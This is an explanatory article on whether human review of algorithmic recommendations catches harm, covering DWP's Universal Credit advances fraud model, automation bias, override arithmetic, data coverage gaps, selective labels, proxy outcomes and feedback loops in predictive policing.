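# Human review of algorithmic recommendations: questions about the data, and whether review catches harm

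## What does it mean to review an algorithmic recommendation?

An algorithmic recommendation is a score, rank, label or proposed action that software produces about a case, such as a benefit claim, a job application or a brain scan. A person may accept or reject it. Organisations use such software when they have more cases than staff can examine closely, or when they hope it will be more accurate than staff. Many keep a person between the recommendation and the action, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require one for high-risk uses. How much harm that person can prevent depends on what they are shown and what they are free to do about it.

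### From past records to a recommendation

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lets people who have claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, ask for an advance before their first payment. A model scores these requests for fraud risk, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reads the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score or learn that the model picked the case. In October 2026, DWP told Parliament that it uses no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). By November, it was testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

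*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, one from hiring and one from medicine. In the hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the system transcribes the answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager decides whom to invite and may ignore the rating. In the medical example, a tool marks suspicious regions on a CT scan of the head and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the scan and decides what to do.

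Systems of this kind usually learn from past records instead of following written rules. Each record pairs what staff knew about a case with how the case ended. For advances, a record contains the characteristics of a claim and the outcome of the earlier request. Training software adjusts a formula to fit the recorded outcomes, and the formula then gives each new request a probability of fraud. Requests with a probability above a chosen cut-off go to staff. Lowering the cut-off sends them more requests, which finds more fraud but also delays more honest people, so choosing the cut-off is a policy decision.

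This procedure does not test whether the recorded outcomes were right. The records also change as staff work. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) includes a diagram of the process in which the outcome of each human review goes back into the algorithm. A reviewer who declines a payment therefore also adds an example that a later version may learn from.

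### Case review, system audit and monitoring

In case review, a person checks one recommendation before anyone acts on it. Its strength is that the reviewer can use knowledge of the particular case. A hiring manager can hear that a bad microphone spoiled a transcript, set the rating aside and judge the answer directly. The same manager is unlikely to notice that transcripts go wrong more often for applicants whose first language is not English, because that pattern shows up only across many applicants. Case review also misses problems in cases that are never sent to a reviewer. DWP's system approves some requests automatically, so a fraudulent request with a low score may pass without any employee looking at it.

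A system audit checks a system's data, design and aggregate results. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July, is one such audit and covers a year of requests. It found that the advances model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but that staff were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group payment after a referral. An employee who approved one 60-year-old's request would have had no reason for alarm, because a single request that is flagged, checked and paid looks like evidence that the safeguard works.

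Audits also have limits. An audit cannot settle whether staff treated a particular claimant correctly, and this one came after a year of decisions. DWP also counted a referral as correct whenever an employee refused payment, so the audit treated employees' decisions as correct even if they were mistaken. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could examine, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

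Monitoring after launch repeats a few aggregate measurements on the live system. In the hiring illustration, a technician watches a dashboard for measures that move out of bounds and for shifts in the ratings of different groups. This detects changes, such as a new kind of applicant or declining accuracy, but can easily miss a fault that was there on the first day, which may show as a flat line. The organisations that run and build a system may be better suited than its front-line users to take responsibility for such patterns. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about hospitals and developers, who can track subgroups at scale while physicians treat patients under time pressure.

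Audits and monitoring both need a way to learn the truth about cases the system did not flag. A random check sample does this by having staff pick cases at random, whatever the system recommended, and examine them in full. DWP sends employees a random sample of low-risk advances for this purpose. In a December 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, the department's top official acknowledged that it still lacks a formal programme to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). DWP instead infers the level from its wider fraud statistics.

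### Accepting too readily and rejecting too readily

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation. Formal permission to override may have little effect in practice. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) describes Polish employment advisers who were allowed to change an algorithm's classification of jobseekers but had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The supervisor reasons that a decision is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it.

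Automation bias is following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning.

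*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with prescribing software, found both kinds of error. Participants acted on false alerts, and when the software failed to warn of a dangerous prescription, they missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without alerts. Omission errors are a problem for any review process because the reviewer has no alert to override.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. The same group of people can err in both directions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two leading answers to a set of low-confidence questions. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

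Those figures do not measure motives. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may be deferring to the machine, or may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. Researchers therefore often use terms that describe only the result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because a warning about automation bias will not help a reviewer who lacks the information to spot the mistake.

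### Three kinds of harm

Case review exists mainly to prevent the most familiar harm, a wrong decision about one person, such as refusing an honest claimant an advance or sending a patient home with a bleed.

Unequal errors between groups are a separate matter, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats inaccurate outputs and unfair outputs as different things for an overseer to detect. For example, the advances model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff refused payment after about the same share of referrals in both groups. A reviewer would find the flags about equally reliable for both. But because the model referred non-UK nationals more often, their requests were also more than twice as likely to be held back and then approved by staff. The median delay was one day. This can happen even if the model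 does not use nationality. DWP assured the UK body that monitors EU citizens' rights after Brexit that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026).

A third harm is that staff do worse with the system than they would have done without it. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts cut errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. No case file would reveal such an effect, so finding it requires a comparison with people who work unaided.

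### Four outcomes and two rates

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers override 60% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 855 correct decisions stand | 95 false overrides | 950 |
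| Recommendation is wrong | 20 missed errors | 30 caught errors | 50 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they override, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Review raises the number of errors from 50 to 115, made up of the 20 that reviewers missed and the 95 that they added. These reviewers are good at distinguishing wrong recommendations from correct ones, but errors still more than double because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

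Can such a review be worth having? It can if the errors it removes are worse than the errors it adds. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Review reduces total harm when

*w* × *c* × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − *w*) × *f* × (cost of a false override).

With the numbers above, review catches 30 errors and adds 95 false overrides, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false override (95 ÷ 30), before counting the reviewers' time. If every recommendation under review is to refuse a payment, a missed error turns away an honest claimant and a false override pays a dishonest one. An organisation can at least debate whether the first is three times as bad. The calculation needs more care for scans, because a clinician who wrongly dismisses a correct warning of bleeding makes a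 false override that leaves the bleed untreated.

The balance also depends on how often the system is wrong. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, these reviewers reduce total harm only when more than one recommendation in seven is wrong. Reviewers who reduce harm with a poor system can therefore increase it when a better one replaces it, even if they work the same way.

The example assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation produces the right decision. That is true of a yes-or-no decision, where the reviewer reverses the recommendation, but often false when there are several possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time.

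The 60% and 10% are also more favorable to reviewers than some measured rates. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. In one condition, participants correctly accepted its advice on 50.8% of all trials and corrected its errors on 10.9%, which gives a catch rate of about 44% and a false override rate of about 32%. In another condition, both rates were lower, at roughly 36% and 23%. Participants were more willing to agree with the AI, but showed no sign of being better at spotting its mistakes. A catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of good review, because a reviewer who overrides every recommendation would catch 100% of the AI's errors.

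Published rates also need care because they can leave out relevant cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts how often people accept correct and incorrect advice only where the advice contradicts their first opinion, so it excludes every case in which the person and the machine began with the same mistake. An organisation's own logs contain even less information. They would show the 125 overrides in the table, but not which 30 were justified, unless someone established the truth by other means.

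### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues, who tested physicians on heart sounds while an AI adviser's performance deteriorated, set out two standards for human oversight. The first is that the reviewer and system together should do better than the system alone, and the second is that they should do at least as well as the person working unaided.

A review can meet either standard and fail the other. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an imaginary hospital where software is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. If doctors who review the software's output reach 85%, they do better than they would alone but worse than the software would. The article, written for a general audience, sums up the research as finding that joint decisions are rarely better than the AI's alone. Now suppose the software breaks down and is right only 60% of the time, and doctors who review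 its output reach 70%. They do better than the software but worse than the 80% they would reach alone, so patients would be better off if the doctors had never seen its output.

When an organisation would otherwise automate the decision, the natural test is whether a reviewer using the system does better than the system alone, because this shows whether the reviewer adds anything. Where staff would otherwise decide for themselves, the minimum is that they do no worse with the system than without it. Their unaided performance is easiest to measure before launch, while some staff still work without the system.

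## Who and what can be missing from the data?

Whether human review does more good than harm depends partly on how often the recommendations are wrong, and the error rate usually varies by kind of case. One reason is poor data coverage, which means that the data contain too few examples of some kinds of case the system will meet. Even millions of training records can give poor coverage if nearly all of them describe the same few kinds of case.

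### People, combinations, variables and periods

Some people are missing from the data altogether. US lenders rely heavily on credit scores, which companies calculate from records of past borrowing. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) estimates that 7.0 million US adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in December 2020. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, issued the correction because the sample used in its 2015 report left out records with only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. That report had estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010. The corrected figure for that year is 13.5 million.

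Combinations of traits can be missing even when each trait is common. The COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating a risk score for criminal defendants, covers 6,889 people. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) found in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* that it includes many Hispanic people and many widowed people but only two who are both. Such gaps are hard to avoid because even a few traits produce many combinations. Two sexes, four age bands, four racial categories and seven marital statuses make 224.

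A missing variable is a relevant fact that the data doesn't record. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites psychologist Paul Meehl's classic 1954 example of a statistical model that predicts who will go to the cinema. Someone with a broken leg will stay at home, but the model can't account for this because its data doesn't include broken legs.

Data can also be out of date. A tool may become less accurate if a hospital replaces the scanner that produced the tool's training images or changes its scanning protocol, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. A sudden change in how common a disease is, as in the COVID-19 pandemic, can have the same effect. Individual records can also become outdated. Kambara estimates that 5.9% of US adults in 2020 had a credit record but no score because the record showed no recent activity.

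### Finding the largest uncovered combinations

Asudeh and colleagues turned the search for missing combinations into a counting problem. They write a pattern as a list with one entry for each attribute, which is either a particular value or X, meaning "any value". With the attributes sex, age, race and marital status, the pattern (X, X, Hispanic, widowed) matches every widowed Hispanic person. The coverage of a pattern *P*, written cov(*P*), is the number of records that match it. For a chosen threshold *τ*, the pattern is uncovered when

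cov(*P*) < *τ*.

One suggested threshold is about 30, in line with advice to survey researchers to include 20 to 50 people from each small subgroup. The right number depends on the task and the model. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) uses a threshold of 200 in a medical illustration, so 150 cases of moderate severity are too few.

If a dataset has too few widowed Hispanic people, it also has too few widowed Hispanic women, and listing every such subgroup would make the main finding hard to see. The search therefore targets maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered patterns that become covered when any one of their values changes to X, which matches any value.

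Suppose a dataset has five records with three yes-or-no attributes, coded 1 and 0: 010, 001, 000, 011 and 001. The threshold is one record. Each entry in a pattern can be 0, 1 or X, where X matches either value, so there are 27 possible patterns. A top-down search starts with XXX, which matches all five records, and then fixes one attribute at a time.

| Pattern | Matching records |
|---|---|
| 0XX | 5 |
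| 1XX | 0 |
| X0X | 3 |
| X1X | 2 |
| XX0 | 2 |
| XX1 | 3 |

No record matches 1XX, so the eight narrower patterns that begin with 1 are also uncovered, and the search discards them without counting their matches. Every remaining pattern has a match, so 1XX is the only maximal uncovered pattern.

A bottom-up search starts with fully specified combinations and adds their counts to count broader patterns, since the records matching 1XX are those matching 1X0 plus those matching 1X1. A third method moves down until it finds an uncovered pattern, moves up to the broadest uncovered pattern above it, and skips everything directly above and below that broadest pattern. No method is fast on every dataset, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

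In the COMPAS data, with a threshold of 10, every value of the four attributes had enough records, so checking one attribute at a time would have found nothing wrong. The search found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved just two attributes. Someone who knows the subject still has to review the list, because some combinations are impossible, such as pregnant men, and others do not matter for the decision. The method also checks only recorded variables, so it cannot reveal a missing one.

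### What "representative" can mean

Developers often defend a dataset by calling it representative. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes three measurable meanings of the word. A sample may include every group in proportion to its share of the population. It may cover the population's full range, whatever the proportions. Or it may consist of typical members, such as one textbook case of each disease.

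Suppose 1% of a population has a condition, and a dataset needs to include at least 30 people who have it. A sample of 500 that mirrors the population would include only five, and it would take a sample of 3,000 to include 30. A sample of 500 could instead be chosen to include 30 people with the condition, but the condition would then seem six times as common as it is. A single textbook case would show what the condition usually looks like, but not how common it is or how much patients differ.

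Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared mirroring and coverage by predicting Californians' incomes from census survey data. They drew samples of 31,306 people. Some samples mirrored California by age, sex and race, while the coverage samples included more people with unusual combinations of characteristics. When tested on other Californians, models trained on the mirroring samples had a lower mean squared error (0.79 against 0.83). When the researchers applied the models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, those trained on the coverage samples did better in 41 of the 50 places.

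The choice matters whenever people use a system outside the place where it was built. The same paper cites a 2020 review of US patient data used to train clinical algorithms. In that review, 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients.

### Why thin coverage raises error

Chance is part of the reason software can misjudge a group that has few people in the data. If 20% of a group will default on a loan, a random sample of ten will include no defaulters about one time in nine, and four or more about one time in eight. Software that learned from either sample would misjudge the group. In a random sample of a thousand, the share of defaulters will nearly always fall between 17% and 23%.

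Training adds to the problem because software is usually trained to minimize the average error over all records, which makes it fit the majority best. If the same facts point to a different outcome in a small group, mistakes about that group barely change the average.

Asudeh and colleagues showed this with the COMPAS data. They trained versions of a model to predict reoffending, with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 Hispanic women in the training data, and tested each version on 20 other Hispanic women. With none in the training data, accuracy for those 20 was below 50%. It rose as the researchers added records, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The figures for the women are rough because each person in a test of 20 accounts for five percentage points of accuracy.

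Later and broader experiments suggest that leaving a group out of the data often does less harm than this. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight comparisons across seven datasets, then tested the models on data that still included it. Among people who had a good outcome, they compared the share in each group that the model correctly identified. In most comparisons, the gap between groups hardly changed. For race in COMPAS, it went from 0.17 to 0.16. In data on who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when the researchers removed every woman, but only to 0.09 when they removed 80% of them. A moderate amount of error in the recorded outcomes did as much harm as removing every woman. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners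 also raised the gap to 0.21.

These results are compatible if a missing group suffers mainly when its outcomes follow a different pattern from everyone else's. Asudeh and colleagues explain a difference in their own results in a similar way. When they removed women of "other races" from training, accuracy was 39% for that group but 59% for men of "other races", and they infer that the men resembled the remaining records more closely. A gap in coverage is therefore a reason to test a system on the missing group, but does not by itself show that the system fails there.

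### What an average hides

Suppose a system is right for 96% of the people in a large group, which makes up 96% of all cases, and for 71% of the people in the remaining 4%. Its overall accuracy is

0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.71 = 0.95.

In 10,000 cases, the system makes 384 errors among 9,600 people and 116 among the other 400. The error rate is about seven times as high in the small group (29% versus 4%), yet overall accuracy is 95%, only one percentage point below that of the large group. If accuracy in the small group fell to 50%, overall accuracy would still be 94%.

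The average also doesn't show where review is useful. The reviewers in the earlier example catch 60% of wrong recommendations and override 10% of correct ones. If those rates hold in both groups, their review increases total errors in the large group and reduces them in the small one, so it helps only the small group if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

Gaps in a model's accuracy may not follow the traits that an organisation records. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 87% overall and ranged from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information, such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray. The researchers then used software to cluster images with similar features and predictions into 15 groups, and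 accuracy across these ranged from 61% to 92%. In the worst group, the model labelled nearly every heart as enlarged. Part of the spread across the 15 groups comes from the method, because the clustering used the model's predictions and enlarged hearts were far more common in some groups than in others.

Another group with low accuracy (76%) was defined partly by pacemakers. The dataset had no pacemaker variable, and the researchers could identify the pattern only because someone else had labelled 200 of the test images. The model also found only 47% of the enlarged hearts. Its average accuracy was still 87% because most of the X-rays showed no enlarged heart, and the model was usually right about those.

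Breaking results down by group does not help much when the groups are tiny. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) lists a subgroup of only six people in the COMPAS data, Native American men aged 25 to 45. A system that is wrong about 39% of such men would still get all six right about one time in twenty.

Public documents for many systems in use do not give even a basic demographic breakdown of the data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared by the US regulator up to 2023 and found demographic characteristics for 4.5% of them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, among 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% of the public summaries gave patients' sex and 15.5% gave race or ethnicity. The two reviews may have counted differently,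 so the higher figures do not prove that reporting improved. A manufacturer may hold data that it left out of the summary, but a hospital that has only the summary cannot tell.

### Credit files with little in them

Even a group with many people in the data can be hard to assess if each person's record contains little information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this problem in US mortgage applications, using credit records from 2009 to 2017. To include rejected applicants, they looked at whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

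Researchers measured a credit score's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Overall, the AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

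Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants to test whether a better formula would narrow these gaps. They trained a separate model for each group and, in another test, gave the groups equal weight. Neither change had much effect, which suggests that the formula was not the main cause. Differences in the applicants' files, including their length, past defaults and mix of loans, accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default, perhaps because a first default is harder to predict for people with less stable incomes.

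When applicants have thin credit files, the lender needs more facts about each of them. Millions of people have thin files, so counting matching records would not reveal the missing information, and adding more such people to the training data would not supply it. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the differences in their approval rates by up to half.

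Credit records have become more complete since the start of the study period. Kambara estimates that the share of adults with a credit score rose from 81.6% in 2010 to 87.5% in 2020. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) still shows 7 million adults with no credit record and 25 million with files too thin to score. Those numbers match the 2020 estimates, so they do not show whether the gap has narrowed since 2020.

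### When a reviewer can fill the gap

A reviewer can make up for a missing variable when they know a reliable fact about the case, understand how it affects the outcome, and can be confident that the system has not already used it. Meehl's broken leg meets all three conditions. A reviewer can also look for such facts. *The Value of Context* (2024) points out that a human evaluator can decide what to find out next based on what they have already learned, while a conventional scoring model works from fixed inputs. For example, a loan officer reviewing an applicant with a thin credit file could ask for proof of rent payments.

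The most easily overlooked condition is that the fact must be new to the system. A loan officer who marks an applicant down for a missed payment that has already lowered the credit score counts that payment twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes a related mistake in its model of assisted decisions: correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as if it came from independent sources.

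Reviewers may also give a new fact too little weight. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something extra. If the cinema model gives an 80% chance of attendance and a reviewer who knows about the broken leg puts it at zero, an equal average is 40%, although the right answer is close to zero. When the reviewer knows nothing extra, the same habit would pull a good prediction towards the reviewer's guess.

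Missing combinations and outdated data are harder to correct from a single case. A reviewer may have seen no more widowed Hispanic defendants than appear in the system's data. A radiologist may know that the hospital has a new scanner but not whether the tool now misses more bleeds, and can see a pacemaker on an X-ray without knowing that the model is less accurate for such patients. A reviewer also can't help an adult with no credit record if the lender's software turns away everyone without a score.

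## How do past decisions distort what the system learned?

Data with good coverage can still mislead, because decisions by judges, loan officers and inspectors determine whose outcomes are observed, and organisations often record a convenient outcome instead of the one they care about. Once software guides these decisions, it also affects the records used to train its next version.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

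A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that person. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to test whether software would make better bail decisions than judges, because released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

Selection bias arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases of interest. Selective labels are one form of it, in which the records contain an outcome only where an earlier decision allowed someone to see it. A lender sees repayment only from applicants it approved, and a benefits agency may learn that a claim was fraudulent only if somebody inspected it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, hiring, social media moderation and wildlife conservation.

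Software trained only on cases with a recorded outcome estimates

P(outcome | features, case was selected).

The features are the recorded facts about a case, and the vertical bar means "given". The organisation needs P(outcome | features), which covers everyone with those features, whatever the earlier decision. The two probabilities are equal if selection was unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same features. They usually differ if the decision-maker relied on relevant information that nobody recorded.

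Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. At the hearing, the judge learns that 50 of them have a relative who will drive them to court, which the records leave out. If released, 10% of these 50 would miss their trial, compared with 50% of the others. If the judge releases only the 50 with a relative, the data on released defendants will show that 10% of those with this record miss trial. The true figure for all 100 is 30%, so a system that recommended releasing everyone with this record would lead to three times as many missed trials as its developers expected.

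The direction of the error depends on whom the decision-makers try to select. Judges try to release people who will return to court, and loan officers try to lend to people who will repay, so their records make the whole population look safer than it is. Fraud inspectors try to select people who have broken the rules, so their records make the population look riskier than it is.

The usual accuracy test doesn't expose the problem. Developers compare the software's predictions with records they set aside before training, but those records also lack outcomes for the defendants whom judges detained. As D’Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve.

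In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for selection bias often fail even when the records include everything relevant to the decision. For example, one correction gives more weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones. If judges detain everyone who faces a certain charge, there are no released defendants with that charge to weight.

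### A fraud gap created by inspections

Suppose a benefits agency serves two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 4% of each group commit fraud. Inspectors check 200 people in group A and 50 in group B, choosing at random within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual frauds | 40 | 40 |
| Claimants inspected | 200 | 50 |
| Frauds found | 8 | 2 |
| Fraud rate among inspected claimants | 4% | 4% |
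| Fraud rate if uninspected claimants count as honest | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A developer who uses only the 250 inspected claims will find the same fraud rate in both groups. A developer who wants an outcome for all 2,000 claimants might record the uninspected ones as honest. This mislabels 32 undetected frauds in group A and 38 in group B, and the data then show four times as much fraud in group A as in group B only because inspectors checked more of group A's claims.

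Inspectors rarely choose claims at random, so the inspected claims can mislead too. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants and commit fraud at the same rate. Inspectors distrust group A, so they check 200 of its members on slight suspicion and find 16 frauds. In group B, they check only the 50 most suspicious people and find 10. The fraud rate among inspected claimants is 8% in group A and 20% in group B, so software trained on these claims would rate group B as two and a half times as risky. If the developer counts uninspected claimants as honest, group A looks riskier instead, at 1.6% against 1.0%.

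### Does a biased history always produce a biased system?

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, show that prejudice in past decisions can make software more favourable to the group that the prejudice harmed. They model police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. An officer uses facts that appear in the records, such as age and location, and others that do not, such as behaviour, to estimate the chance of finding contraband. The officer searches a white pedestrian if the estimate is at least *c*, and a Black pedestrian if it is at least *c* − *τ*, where *τ* measures the officer's bias.

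Among searched people with the same recorded features, the share carrying contraband equals

average risk of everyone with those features + extra risk of the people whom officers chose to search.

As *τ* grows, officers search Black pedestrians who look less suspicious, so the extra risk shrinks. If *τ* is as large as *c*, officers search every Black pedestrian and the extra risk is zero. Software trained on the results of these searches therefore predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians when the officers are more biased. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It can also occur in hiring, when managers hold Black applicants to a higher standard and hire only unusually strong ones. The strong performance of those employees raises the software's predictions for later Black applicants.

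The reversal depends on what developers train the software to predict. The software inherits officers' bias if developers train it to predict whether an officer will search someone, or if they count everyone whom officers did not search as carrying nothing, as in the fraud example. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software commonly train it on past hiring decisions, which is equivalent to predicting the search.

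They tested the argument on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. To imitate officers with different degrees of bias, they treated some searches as if they had never happened. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the software. As the simulated bias grew, software trained only on search results placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Both other training methods placed more Black people there.

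This comparison between more and less biased officers does not show that any of the resulting systems is fair. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers record what they find honestly and that their bias consists of a lower threshold for searching. They acknowledge that bias from stereotypes, or from less accurate judgements about one group, may have other effects. Forbidding the software to use race can also change the result in either direction. To predict how past prejudice will affect a system, one therefore needs to know whether the prejudice determined which cases have outcomes or changed the outcomes that were recorded.

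### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Organisations often train software on a proxy outcome, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs. Selected patients could receive extra help, including specially trained nurses and additional primary-care visits, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

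The software predicted the cost of each patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was, since sicker people generally cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average.

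To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until those at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors advised on those from the 55th to the 96th. A doctor who knew about a patient's illnesses could correct a score in that range. But doctors were not consulted about sick patients whose low past spending had put them below the 55th percentile. The software could predict costs accurately and still rank patients badly by need, so checking its predictions against later bills would not have revealed the mistake.

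A proxy outcome can also suffer from selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of foster-care placement, which child-welfare agencies can observe only for reports that staff choose to investigate. Placement is also an official decision, so it imperfectly measures whether a child is in danger. Similarly, courts can observe rearrest before trial only for defendants whom judges release, and rearrest depends partly on where police look.

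Even an accurate measure of need may be the wrong target if the aim is to help the people who will benefit most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses a US programme that scored unemployed people by how long they were likely to stay on benefits and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. Black and colleagues found in 2003 that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Ordinary records cannot directly show how much the services helped any one person, because each person either received them or did not.

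### How a mistaken pattern sustains itself

In the first version of the fraud example, inspectors found eight frauds in group A and two in group B. Suppose the agency can carry out 250 inspections a year and divides them in proportion to the frauds it found. It will again inspect 200 people in group A and 50 in group B, and on average will again find eight frauds in group A and two in group B. The new data will seem to confirm the old pattern. If the agency instead spends all 250 inspections on the group with more recorded fraud, it will find about ten frauds in group A and none in group B.

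This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations affect the outcomes that staff record, and those records affect later recommendations. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to decide where to send patrols. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this in 2016 with PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other US cities were using. PredPol treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate of further incidents nearby.

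Lum and Isaac combined police records from Oakland, California, with an artificial population of likely drug users based on public health data. When they updated the training data with crimes that patrols discovered, PredPol repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated rate of drug crime.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the result with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. Let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of red and black balls, and let *λ*<sub>A</sub> and *λ*<sub>B</sub> be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to each area. The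 probability that the next additional ball is red is

*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>).

In the urn, an area with more balls gets more visits, which produce more discoveries and so more balls. If officers visited both areas equally often, the probability would depend only on the crime rates, not on the numbers of balls.

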